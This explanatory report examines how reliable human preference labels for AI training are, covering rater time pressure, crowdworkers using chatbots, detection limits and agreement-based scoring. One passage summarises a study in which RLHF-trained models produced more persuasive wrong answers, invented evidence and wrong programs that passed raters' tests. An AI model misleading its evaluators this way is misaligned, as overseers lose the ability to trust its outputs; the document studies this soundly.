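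Later studies have found similar weaknesses. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026), 19 people judged answers correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw the answer alone and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. That difference is too small to show that the extra reading did harm, but it didn't visibly help.

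In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), when participants saw an answer without explanation or sources, they agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. They spent about 53 seconds on the wrong answers and 63 on the right ones. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the agreement rates don't carry over to ordinary rating. Still, the times suggest that people stop checking once an answer seems right. If so, a longer time limit helps only when something has made them suspicious.

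In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had fifty people compare pairs of chatbot answers and explain why they preferred the one they had picked. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet, as "specific and accurate". Explanations written after an unnoticed swap were as long as genuine ones and took as long to write. Wu didn't vary the time allowed either, but the result weakens the common safeguard of asking raters for written reasons, because a reviewer can't assume those reasons led to the choice.

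### Three minutes for a long text

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people strict time limits and compared how often they accepted wrong answers from a model before and after it was trained with RLHF. In one task, 35 people hired through the freelancing site Upwork had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a passage was right. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for it. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which most adults would need around 15 minutes to read. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run tests on it. Correct judgments earned more than incorrect ones in both tasks, with $3 rather than $1.50 for the passages.

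| Task and source of the reward in training | Wrong answers accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passages, chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely improved the models' correctness, but it made their wrong answers more persuasive. Their arguments about the passages became more consistent, and their invented evidence became more believable. Wrong programs became harder to read, yet often passed the few tests that the students wrote. The raters still put in the time after RLHF, using the full three minutes on the passages as before and slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds on average, up from 540). In the first passage setup, their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing.

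In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious faults in the training. The code cut the stories so short that in 86–88% of cases the model didn't have enough information to find the right answer. The reward model saw none of the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding good. In the one setup they retrained, using a newer model and fixing these faults, correctness rose from 49% to 72%. The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

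Chandna and his co-authors didn't repeat the human test, and their criticism doesn't invalidate its result. People with three minutes and money at stake accepted about two thirds of the models' persuasive wrong answers, however the models came to write them. The experiment can't show how much of that was due to the time limit, because Wen and colleagues had no group without one. The answer key came from readers with unlimited time, which suggests that more time would have helped.

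### Can quick judgments be as good as slow ones?

Time pressure sometimes improves labels. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues, 2016), crowdworkers judged whether documents were relevant to a topic. Their judgments agreed more with editors' judgments when time was limited, and the best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work* (2024), people sorted pictures with good accuracy even though they saw each one only briefly, for a tenth of a second in one group. A time limit may keep workers focused when they can see everything they need at a glance.

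Studies that simply compare fast and slow workers also find little difference. In *Much Ado About Time* (2016), workers who spent longer labeling videos found slightly more of what the videos contained (a correlation of 0.23), but their labels were hardly more precise (0.04). The correlation between time and accuracy was 0.10 among people checking factual claims in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), and below 0.04 in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues.

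Such correlations can hide a real benefit of time, because hard items take longer and also produce more mistakes. Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift–diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. In its simplest form,

P(better answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average time = (a / v) · tanh(av)

Here v is how fast evidence for the better answer builds up, a is how much evidence the rater demands before choosing, and tanh is a function that climbs from 0 toward 1. The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with a gap of 2av. Take v as 2 for a clear pair of answers and 0.5 for a close one, and let a hasty rater demand half as much evidence as a careful one (0.75 against 1.5). With time in minutes before conversion, the model gives:

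| Pair | Rater | Average time | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Careful | 45 seconds | 99.8% |
| Clear | Hasty | 20 seconds | 95% |
| Close | Careful | 114 seconds | 82% |
| Close | Hasty | 32 seconds | 68% |

Rushing lowers accuracy by about 5 percentage points on the clear pair and 14 on the close one. Yet the slowest judgments in the table are wrong far more often than the careful rater's quick ones, so pooling easy and hard pairs can make extra time look useless or even harmful. *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015) found similar variation in real data, with slower workers doing better on some items, worse on others, and about the same on others.

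Differences between workers can also obscure the link between speed and accuracy. Everyone in the emissions experiment saw the same ten tables, so easier tables can't explain why speed and accuracy weren't correlated across workers. But when Beck and colleagues sorted workers into four groups by speed and adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and attitudes to AI, the slower groups were more accurate and missed fewer errors, though they also flagged more correct figures. Taking more time only helped so much, since workers caught 82% of typing errors but only 31% of errors that required understanding the reporting rules.

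Experiments that assign time limits avoid much of this confusion, and they suggest that people judge truth better with more time. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2022) found that people under time pressure were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but no more likely to call headlines true overall. *AI-supported real-time news evaluation reveals effects of time constraint on misinformation discernment* (2026) sent current headlines to people's phones during the day and found that a seven-second limit made false news seem more accurate but did not change ratings of true news. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) found that people with enough time were better at judging whether sources were relevant and trustworthy. Within that group, however,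 people who could use a language model throughout scored 34% on judging trustworthiness, compared with 44% for people without one.

None of these experiments used preference labels, but together they suggest that the harm from time pressure depends on what the rater has to judge. A short time limit may do little damage when the rater is judging whether a reply sounds condescending, but a lot when the reply contains a dosage or legal deadline that the rater should look up.

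Direct evidence of how time pressure affects labels is scarce because standard preference datasets don't record how long raters took, according to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026). The paper recommends that developers start recording response times, partly because a quick choice can indicate a strong preference as well as a careless rater. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) used response times to learn preferences between images more accurately than from choices alone. Response times may be harder to interpret for longer text. *ResponseRank* (2025) gained little from those in MultiPref, a preference dataset, probably because the rating procedure was complicated.

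Raters can also change how long they appear to take. Cox reported that reviewers on OpenAI projects treat very fast work as a possible sign of AI use. A rater who has picked an answer in ten seconds therefore has a reason to wait before clicking.

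## How often do raters hand the work to language models?

A chatbot can pick one of two answers and write a sensible reason for the choice within seconds. The best measurements of how often paid workers use chatbots to do their tasks date from 2023 and cover short writing jobs, where language models seem to have produced around a third of the submitted texts. There is testimony that raters also do this when producing the preference labels that AI developers buy, but apparently no published measurement of how often.

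### Medical summaries on Mechanical Turk

In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1 to condense the abstract of a medical paper from about 400 words to about 100. The study ran around the start of June 2023, about six months after ChatGPT's release. They expected each summary to take four minutes, or $15 an hour. They picked a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, and their instructions didn't mention AI. Forty-four workers produced 46 usable summaries.

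To find out which summaries came from a chatbot, the researchers trained a classifier, a program that estimates the probability that a language model wrote a text. The human examples were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries that workers had written for an experiment published in 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The machine examples were 320 summaries that ChatGPT wrote when given the task instructions. The classifier was right 99% of the time on examples held back from training and 97% of the time on abstracts that were new to it.

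The estimate depends on how confident the classifier must be before a summary counts as machine-written. With a cut-off of 50%, the researchers counted 21 of the 46 summaries (46%), and with a cut-off of 98%, they counted 15 (33%). Their headline range of 33–46% reflects only this choice. Because the sample is small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 61%.

A script on the page also recorded keystrokes, including copy and paste. Workers had pasted text into 41 of the 46 summaries, but this is weak evidence by itself because many of them were reusing phrases from the abstract. However, 13 of the pasted summaries shared almost no wording with the abstract, and the classifier flagged 10 of those at the stricter cut-off. The text pasted into those 13 must have come from somewhere else, most likely a chatbot, though a worker could also have written it in a word processor.

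The other five summaries were typed straight into the box, and the classifier labeled all of them human. With only five summaries, this is weak evidence that the classifier rarely flags human writing by mistake. A classifier that wrongly flagged 45% of human summaries would still get all five right about one time in 20.

The classifier could also have made errors that its test scores don't measure, because the researchers tested it on untouched ChatGPT text and on human text from before ChatGPT. It might have missed a worker who rewrote half of a chatbot's summary, or flagged one who wrote her own and ran it through a grammar checker.

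### A larger test, with bans and obstacles

The same researchers repeated the task on Prolific, a website that recruits people for academic studies, with two Prolific employees and one Microsoft employee joining the team. *Communications of the ACM* published the results in 2025 as *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, but the data are from July 2023. In the first part, 161 workers wrote summaries without being given any instructions about AI.

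This time the researchers turned the classifier's output into an estimate in three ways. Counting every summary above 50% gave 33.3%. Averaging the probabilities, after adjusting them to match how often the classifier was right, gave 35.2%. Correcting the simple count for the classifier's known errors gave 35.4%. The usual form of that correction is

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

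where the hit rate is the share of machine-written texts that the classifier flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of human texts that it flags by mistake.

Copy-and-paste data again provided a check on the classifier, which had no access to it. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries by workers who had pasted text and 9% of the others. If all of that 9% were false alarms and the hit rate was 95%, the formula would lower the estimate from 33.3% to about 28%. Some of the workers who didn't paste may have retyped a chatbot's summary by hand, which would make the correction smaller, but either way the estimate changes by only a few points.

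For the second part, the researchers randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Some workers got an indirect request to write "in your own words", while others got a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning about monitoring. The researchers also put obstacles in some workers' way, either by showing the abstract as an image, so that nobody could copy its text, or by disabling copy and paste. A preprint by Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) gives the estimated share of machine-written summaries for each version:

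| Request | No obstacle | Abstract as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Each figure has a margin of error of roughly four to seven points, so small differences between figures mean little. Across all nine versions, the direct request and both obstacles significantly reduced AI use, while the indirect request had no clear effect. Combining the direct request with either obstacle cut estimated AI use by a little over 40%, but about one in six summaries submitted under those conditions still appeared to come from a language model.

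Afterward, the researchers asked the workers whether they had used ChatGPT. Among those with no restrictions, 15.8% said yes. Among those who had received the direct request but faced no obstacle, only 3.0% did, although the classifier's estimate for that group was 24.0%. With about 80 workers in each group, 3% is two or three people, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But the request seems to have reduced admissions far more than use. A vendor that bans AI and then surveys its raters should expect the survey to undercount use in the same way.

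The researchers also identified 31 workers whose AI use was close to certain, because they had finished impossibly fast or had pasted in leftovers from ChatGPT's web page. Only 11 of them admitted it. Another 31 workers admitted to using ChatGPT although they showed neither of these signs and the classifier had not flagged them.

Workers who admitted using AI took about 22% less time, saving about 50 seconds on a four-minute task. When there was an obstacle, the researchers found no significant time saving by any measure, which suggests that obstacles work by making AI less worth using. Younger workers used AI slightly more, and people who often used ChatGPT in daily life were much more likely to use it for the task. Knowing that researchers were studying AI use made no difference.

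The machine-written summaries were more alike than the human ones, scoring 45.6% against 27.1% on a measure of similarity. They also kept more of the keywords that carried an abstract's essential information, 40.1% compared with 31.2%. Directly asking workers not to use AI lowered the share of keywords kept by about six points. The researchers suspect that the request made workers wary of borrowing phrases from the abstract.

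A customer who only wants good summaries might therefore be happy with the AI versions, but a developer buying preference labels wants to know what people prefer. The developer could get labels from a language model much more cheaply by running the model directly.

These results are more than three years old. ChatGPT gained the ability to read images while the researchers were still writing the paper, so showing the text as an image would deter far fewer people now. Some tools also no longer require copying and pasting.

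### What workers and researchers report

Self-reports cover more kinds of work, but they depend on people's honesty and memory. *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025) surveyed about 800 Prolific users, and 34% reported using language models to help them answer open-ended survey questions. The researchers had promised participants that admitting it wouldn't affect their chances of joining future studies, which should have made them more candid than they would be with an employer.

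The figure counts people rather than answers, and most of these people used AI only some of the time. *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (Zulkey, 2024), an article from Stanford's business school, reports that about a quarter of participants said they sometimes used AI and fewer than 10% said they did so very often. Suppose 25% of participants used AI for one answer in five, and 9% used it for four in five. About 12% of all answers would then have involved a language model.

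Participants most often used AI for help expressing their thoughts, and many turned to it when they found the instructions unclear. Money mattered less than one might expect. Raters also complain about unclear instructions, and their projects often ask them to explain their choices in writing. Fatigue may also contribute, since 40% of participants had taken seven or more surveys in the previous 24 hours. People who never used AI tended to say it would be cheating or would spoil the research.

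How often raters use language models seems to depend heavily on the platform. Christoforou, Demartini and Otterbacher (2024), in *Generative AI in Crowdwork for Web and Social Media Research*, surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk, Clickworker and Prolific twice. Mechanical Turk workers reported using generative AI much more often than workers on the other two platforms, and use didn't change between the surveys. A rate measured on one platform is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another, and developers buy most of their preference labels on platforms that have been studied less.

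Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen responses they believed came from a language model. Many of the 100 had used crowdworkers for work close to that of AI developers, 58 to evaluate a model's output and 38 to train models.

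This 44% is the share of researchers who noticed at least one suspicious answer, not the rate of AI use. If only 1% of answers were recognizably machine-written, a researcher who collected 200 would still have an 87% chance of receiving at least one. The figure also leaves out researchers who received machine-written answers but didn't notice them. Researchers with more than five years' experience were more likely to have noticed suspicious answers (60%), perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting them.

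The 44 researchers mostly relied on impressions to detect AI use. Of these, 28 mentioned a typical AI writing style and 28 mentioned unusually fast work, while only five had used an automatic detector. Nine had heard about the AI use from the workers. Of the 155 researchers who answered this survey about AI use, nine said they had used AI to fill in parts of it, though nobody had asked them not to.

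### The dispute over survey panels

Some survey answers may come entirely from AI. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed in the journal PNAS that AI could complete online surveys and pass the standard quality checks. His study did not establish how often this happened.

Prolific tried to measure this with its own detection tool. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's researchers bought about 4,800 survey responses through 12 firms and flagged fewer than 1% as probably not written by a human. They flagged about 16% of a separate 400 responses from Mechanical Turk.

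Language models may have produced few of the Mechanical Turk responses. The responses were inconsistent and showed poor understanding of the questions, whereas the chatbots the researchers tested on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, the Prolific employee who led the study, thinks the responses came from old-fashioned scripted bots that fill in forms.

Westwood had turned down an invitation to work on the study. He objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result because it sells access to survey participants. He also objects that nobody outside the company can check the detection tool. Two of the authors work for Prolific and a third used to advise it. The academics among the other authors told Retraction Watch that the company hadn't paid them.

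In the company's own test, the tool caught all 125 surveys that AI had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had completed. A test with only 124 human surveys could easily miss a false-alarm rate of up to about 2.4%. That is higher than the share flagged at the 12 firms, so even the few flagged responses may have come from people. Missed cases are a bigger worry, because Prolific chose the five AI systems in the test, and one built to avoid detection may be harder to catch. The participants also had high approval ratings, which probably made them more reliable than average.

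Westwood's objections are a reason to test the result independently, but they don't show that it is wrong. Natalia Pinzón of the University of California, Davis, who studies survey fraud and took no part in the work, called it rigorous. Gordon also co-wrote the 2023 summary study, which reported an unflattering result for his own employer's platform, putting AI use there at about a third.

A rate below 1% and a rate of a third can both be right, because they concern different behavior. Prolific validated its tool on surveys that AI had completed from start to finish. That test didn't measure how well the tool detects a person who reads the questions, ticks the boxes and asks a chatbot for one paragraph. Such partial help is probably more common among raters than full automation, at least for now. Gordon said that things were changing too fast for him to predict even a couple of months ahead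 with much confidence.

### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

Evidence about commercial training work comes mainly from the people who do it. One of the OpenAI contractors who spoke to Cox said they saw others use AI "all the time" and that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Two of Cox's sources said people had lost their jobs over it. Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor had wanted "a little boost" and said the job gave them no joy.

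These accounts agree, and internal documents show that the project's managers took the problem seriously. But they don't include a rate. A hundred dismissals among ten thousand contractors might well look like "tons" to a colleague, but would be only 1%. Mercor must know roughly how many people it has removed, but it gave no number in its statement to Cox. The company said that its contracts strictly forbid using language models to complete projects and that it invests heavily in detecting misuse.

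New Scientist found raters who admitted to handing their work to language models, in an investigation published by early July 2026. In *Njerëzit e punësuar për të stërvitur AI pranojnë se po përdorin AI*, an Albanian summary of the investigation, Benja (2026) says that many people paid to train the most advanced models use chatbots such as ChatGPT for their tasks, against company rules. A forum thread started by Infrapink quotes two of the workers under changed names.

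"Alice" felt "not in the slightest" guilty about using ChatGPT. She said that only the sloppiest users get caught, because anyone else can tell the chatbot to avoid telltale habits such as too many em dashes. She knows only that nobody has caught her so far, but if she is right, the raters who are dismissed are mostly the careless ones, and the number of dismissals is a poor guide to how many raters use chatbots.

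"Bob", who worked for Scale AI's platform Outlier, secretly used AI for his training tasks. He was then promoted to a job catching others who did the same, partly by checking screenshots of their desktops. He said management wavered between mild tolerance and an outright ban. If so, AI use at Outlier may have changed from month to month with the rules. Leaked Scale AI documents describe contributors submitting reasoning written by ChatGPT, which suggests he wasn't the only one using AI this way.

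### Why reviewers can't be sure

The instructions for reviewers on OpenAI projects forbid GPTZero and all other AI detectors because they are "not reliable". Reviewers instead look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation and very fast work, and are supposed to judge the overall pattern. They mustn't tell raters what made them suspicious, since that would help raters hide their AI use. Reviewers can't use AI for their own work either, even to correct their grammar or translate a comment. Scale AI, by contrast, told supervisors in memos from 2023 and 2024 to run submissions through a detector.

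The available tests support the ban on detectors. In the Mechanical Turk study, Veselovsky and colleagues gave GPTZero ten summaries that ChatGPT had written, and it recognized six. They also note that OpenAI's own detector recognized only 26% of machine-written texts. The classifier Veselovsky and colleagues built did much better because it handled only one task and one chatbot, and they had examples of human work from before chatbots were available. A vendor with hundreds of projects and raters who can choose among dozens of models has none of these advantages. Research that Velutharambath and colleagues review shows that detectors get much worse when someone paraphrases the text or when the subject differs from their training examples. Text that a person and a model wrote together is even harder to detect.

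Even a fairly good detector would accuse many innocent raters. Suppose raters use AI for 100 out of 1,000 tasks. A detector that catches 60% of those tasks and wrongly flags 5% of the rest will flag 60 tasks done with AI and 45 done without it, so more than four in ten accusations would be false.

Judging a rater on many tasks is better in principle. With the same detector, a rater who never uses AI has only about a one in 400 chance of getting five or more flags in 20 tasks, while one who always uses it is almost certain to get that many. But this assumes that false alarms occur at random. A rater who writes in a formal, tidy style, perhaps because she learned English at school, may trigger them repeatedly.

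Human reviewers have the same problem, and they rarely find out whether they were right. Contractors on the OpenAI projects often post examples in Slack and ask whether they are AI-generated. One contractor told Cox that the answer is usually yes. But people post examples that already look suspicious, and those who reply have no way to check their answers.

### From writing to choosing

Almost all of the measured tasks involved writing, but preference labeling involves choosing between answers. A chatbot can save even more time on choosing than on writing when the answers are long, because the rater can paste them in without reading them. But a pair of short jokes takes less time to read than to paste.

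Other differences between crowdwork and commercial rating could make AI use either more or less common among commercial raters. The summary writers on Mechanical Turk had no instructions against AI and little to lose, whereas a rater at Mercor can lose a well-paid job. But the rater's tasks are longer and harder, so using a model saves more than 50 seconds, and the chatbots of 2026 are far better than those of 2023. Raters who copy a model's choices may even get higher agreement scores. The evidence is consistent with models producing anywhere from a few percent to well over a third of commercial preference labels, and the share probably varies widely between projects.

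Methods that look for machine-written text would also struggle to narrow that range, because the label contains no text. Janet Xu, one of the researchers behind the Prolific survey, drew a distinction for Zulkey between people who use AI to express their own opinion and people who borrow an opinion from it. One rater might read both answers about cooked rice, pick A, and ask a chatbot to write up her reasons. Another might let the chatbot pick, then type a reason in her own words. A perfect text detector would flag only the first rater, even though she chose her label herself and the second rater took hers from the chatbot.

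## What happens when raters are scored on agreement?

If a rater lets a chatbot choose between two answers, her label contains no text for a reviewer to inspect, but the vendor can still compare it with other raters' labels for the same pair. The vendor can do this for almost any task because it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

*Trick or Treat*, a 2014 study by Gao, Mao and colleagues of people paid to match one another's answers, notes that working out the right answer may cost more than the label is worth, and that some questions don't have one. A reviewer can look up how long cooked rice keeps, but not whether a reply is "appropriately warm".

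### Why agreement usually goes with accuracy

Suppose two raters judge the same pair of answers separately, and each picks the better one 75% of the time. They are both right 56.25% of the time and both wrong 6.25% of the time, so they agree on 62.5% of pairs. When they agree, they are right 90% of the time, which is about as accurate as a majority vote among five such raters.

Agreement can also separate better raters from worse ones. If her peers are right 75% of the time, a rater who is right a share q of the time has

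match rate = 0.25 + 0.5 × q

A rater who clicks at random scores 50% on agreement, a careful rater scores 62.5%, and a rater who is right 90% of the time scores 70%. If the vendor set a cut-off halfway between the random clickers and the careful raters, after 100 comparisons it would catch about nine in ten clickers but also fail about one in ten careful raters. After 400, it would misjudge fewer than one in 100 of either group. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini, 2020) describes collecting several answers to the same task as a common way to remove noise and random answers.

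These calculations assume that raters make mistakes independently and report what they think. A rater who knows her income depends on matching other people has a reason to report something other than what she thinks.

### Hiding a flaw that others will miss

Suppose a rater notices a subtle error in an answer and expects 80% of raters to miss it. She earns $1 if her verdict matches that of a randomly chosen peer. She can expect to earn 80 cents on average if she hides the error, compared with 20 cents if she reports it. Reporting it earns her more only if she expects more than half of the other raters to report it too.

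She can expect 20 cents for reporting the error only if everyone else who spots it reports it too. If half of them keep quiet for the same reason she might, only 10% of raters report it, and she can expect 10 cents for reporting it and 90 for staying silent. Reporting earns her even less if she is compared with the majority of five peers. If each peer has a 20% chance of reporting the error, a majority will report it only about 6% of the time.

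A rater scored on agreement predicts other raters' labels instead of judging the answer. Her wrong labels are also systematic, because she doesn't report the errors that most people miss, even when she sees them. In experiments by Hosking and colleagues, the errors people missed were often factual errors in confident answers.

A rater can also match her peers without reading the answers. In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) analyzed students who grade one another's essays. A student can work out how good an essay is, or glance at its length, formatting and grammar. Everyone sees the same surface features, so students who grade by them can agree perfectly with less effort. Gao and her co-authors prove that a payment rule based only on the students' reports can't guarantee that careful, honest grading will always pay every student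 best. Unless the designer knows in advance how the students' judgments are distributed, the rule can't distinguish agreement on the judgment a teacher wants from agreement on some other feature that all the students notice.

Length could play the same role in preference labeling. Two raters who always choose the longer answer agree on every pair, while the two careful raters in the earlier example agree on 62.5% of pairs. Raters can settle on length without discussing it if each expects the other to favor longer answers.

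### An experiment with Halloween candy

*Trick or Treat* tested whether people would give up honest answers to match each other. Groups of three workers on Mechanical Turk played 20 rounds of a game in which each privately received a piece of candy, either M&M's or gummy bears. All three pieces came from the same house, so a player who got one kind had reason to think the others had too. Each player then told a clown which kind they had received, and the clown paid them according to whether their claim matched another player's.

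Each player earned $1.50 if both claimed M&M's and $1.20 if both claimed gummy bears. A mismatch paid 10 or 30 cents. Players would average 91 cents a round if everyone told the truth. They couldn't talk to each other, but they could see a summary of earlier claims.

The share of games in which all three players always claimed M&M's, whatever they had received, rose from 8% to about 46%. Only 5% of games ended with everyone telling the truth. When the researchers made both kinds of match pay $1.50, players in 36% of games settled on gummy bears, which were slightly more common. Players said afterward that they had chosen gummy bears on purpose once they noticed this.

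The researchers then tried two more complicated payment rules for groups of four, designed to make it impossible or unprofitable for everyone to give the same answer. Few groups settled on a single answer, but none settled on the truth. When players instead worked alone for a flat 90 cents a round, two thirds told the truth in every round. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, concludes that paying for matching answers made players less truthful here, because people often told the truth even with no financial reason to.

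Coordination was easier in the game than it usually is in rating work. Players knew from the instructions that they could claim either candy and that the clown couldn't check, and they saw what others had claimed after every round. A rater is told to judge honestly and may learn her agreement score only occasionally. But honesty was also easier in the game, because players only had to report what they had, while a rater has to read two long answers before she can form an honest opinion.

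Other experiments have had better results. *Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared 14 incentives, and docking pay for disagreement did well. Workers in the study analyzed a website's content more accurately when they had to think about how their peers would respond and their pay depended on it. This is compatible with the candy game result if the most natural guess about other people's answers in the website task was usually the right answer. In the candy game, a player could predict the others better by ignoring her own candy.

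### Six careful raters and four copiers

Agreement scores can also mislead a vendor even when nobody is trying to raise them. Suppose ten raters label the same set of pairs. Six are careful. Each of them is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The other four paste every pair into the same language model, which is right 70% of the time, and submit its choice.

Two careful raters agree on 62.5% of pairs. A careful rater and a copier agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 0.75 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.30 = 60% of the time. Two copiers always agree. Each rater's average agreement with the other nine is therefore

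careful rater: (5 × 62.5% + 4 × 60%) / 9 ≈ 61%

copier: (3 × 100% + 6 × 60%) / 9 ≈ 73%

A vendor that required 65% agreement would dismiss all six careful raters and keep all four copiers. If it then took a majority vote, breaking ties at random, it would get these results:

| Raters kept | Average agreement between two raters | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 66% | 81% |
| The six careful raters | 62.5% | 90% |
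| The four copiers | 100% | 70% |

The vendor could report to its customer that agreement had risen from 66% to 100%, although the labels had become less accurate.

In a group of ten raters, copying gains an advantage once two of them copy the same model. A lone copier scores 60%, slightly less than the nine careful raters. With two copiers, the copiers score 64% and the careful raters 62%. A careful rater who notices that colleagues now outscore her has a new reason to start copying.

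Real copiers wouldn't agree on every pair, because they use different models and the same model can give different answers. But four copiers would still outscore the careful raters if they matched each other more than about 64% of the time. Two people who are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes match 58% of the time, so the models would need to share only some of their mistakes to pass 64%.

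Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) analyze this problem in general terms in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They treat a language model's answer as a signal that any worker can get without effort, and note that such signals sometimes correlate more strongly than careful judgments do. They tested five language models on two datasets of subjective labels. Separate answers from the models usually remained correlated even after the researchers controlled for a model's answer to the same question. The researchers simulated the cheaters, so their results don't show how many workers copy or how much copying raises agreement scores on a real project.

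The example also depends on the model being less accurate than the careful raters. If it were right 85% of the time, the filter would keep the better labels. This could well happen with factual questions that the best current models answer more reliably than a hurried rater. On questions of taste, though, the developer wants people's own preferences.

### Fear of rejection

The best evidence about how workers respond to the risk of losing pay comes from Mechanical Turk, where clients can reject work without giving a reason. For *Taking a HIT*, McInnis, Cosley and colleagues (2016) collected 1,092 comments on the site's terms from 391 American workers, and 437 of the comments were about rejection. Workers accepted that clients should reject careless work, but complained about rejections caused by broken forms, vague criteria or a client's wish to avoid paying.

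Workers protected themselves by avoiding unfamiliar clients and choosing short tasks with clear standards. One used a character counter to write 50 characters more than the minimum. Another said that many workers put in hours of work, much of it researching how to avoid unfair rejections. These workers were trying to satisfy whoever would judge them, and often had to guess what that person wanted.

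McInnis and colleagues report no strategies that involve guessing the majority's answer, so their study explains why a worker might conform but isn't evidence that workers do. The commenters may also have been unusually unhappy, since 90% rated their trust in Mechanical Turk at or below the middle of the scale. Still, a later survey, *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), also found workers frustrated by unexplained rejections. They considered some quality checks, including minimum response times, biased and largely ineffective.

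Workers may also agree because someone above them has decided the answer. *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020) draws on fieldwork at two image-labeling companies, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and on 24 interviews with workers, managers and engineers. At the Buenos Aires company, some workers created labels and others confirmed or corrected each one. When people disagreed about what a label meant, managers often imposed the client's view in team meetings. The researchers also saw teams reach agreement democratically, and saw some workers resist.

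On one project in Sofia, workers outlined damage on photographs of cars and classified its severity. A worker named Ali briefed the others and reviewed their work every day, but he didn't know what the client planned to do with the pictures. He said clients' instructions normally contained everything the team needed. If the vendor on such a project measures agreement with the reviewer, it learns how closely workers follow his reading of the instructions. That may be what the client wants, but matching labels provide no independent evidence that his reading is right.

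### Collusion on gold questions

Raters can also coordinate deliberately. Checco and colleagues cite earlier research on groups of workers who defeat majority-vote checks by agreeing in advance on which answer to give. Gold questions are supposed to prevent this.

But experts have to write the answers to gold questions, so a project can afford only a small set and reuses the same questions. Workers who compare the questions they have seen can identify which ones are probably tests. They could then answer those carefully and rush through the rest.

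Checco and colleagues built a system that flags likely gold questions and ran it on records of real crowdwork to see how much time workers could save by colluding. In the largest set, 230 workers had made about 76,000 judgments, and 4.3% of the questions were gold. If every worker had colluded, they could have skipped half of the questions, saved about half of their time and still stayed above the 70% accuracy that the platform required. The researchers estimate that the saving would have been negligible if only one in ten had taken part.

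The researchers then tested a version of the tool with 244 real workers from 46 countries. Workers who saw every gold question flagged spent more time on those questions but didn't neglect the others. Once they were used to the tool, they were more accurate on the unflagged questions than workers without it. Checco and colleagues suggest that knowing which questions were tests may have made the work less stressful. When the flags were unreliable, workers behaved as if they had no tool.

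The trial participants knew the client had supplied the tool, which may have kept them honest. The researchers didn't find out whether workers would choose to use such a tool, and they didn't observe any real collusion.

Gold questions also need clear, objective answers, so in preference work they can test raters only on pairs where one response is plainly better. A rater might judge those pairs carefully and choose the longer response everywhere else. On subjective tasks, the vendor might take its answer key from earlier majority votes. The gold questions would then also measure agreement with other raters, and the key would be wrong wherever most of those raters missed something.

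### Consensus meetings at GlobalLogic

The most direct recent testimony about preference work comes from workers at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces an investigation for which the journalist Varsha Bansal interviewed ten current and former workers there. One who had worked on Gemini and on the AI summaries in Google's search results described choosing between two responses to a prompt. Other raters then received the same task, and raters who disagreed had to attend a consensus meeting.

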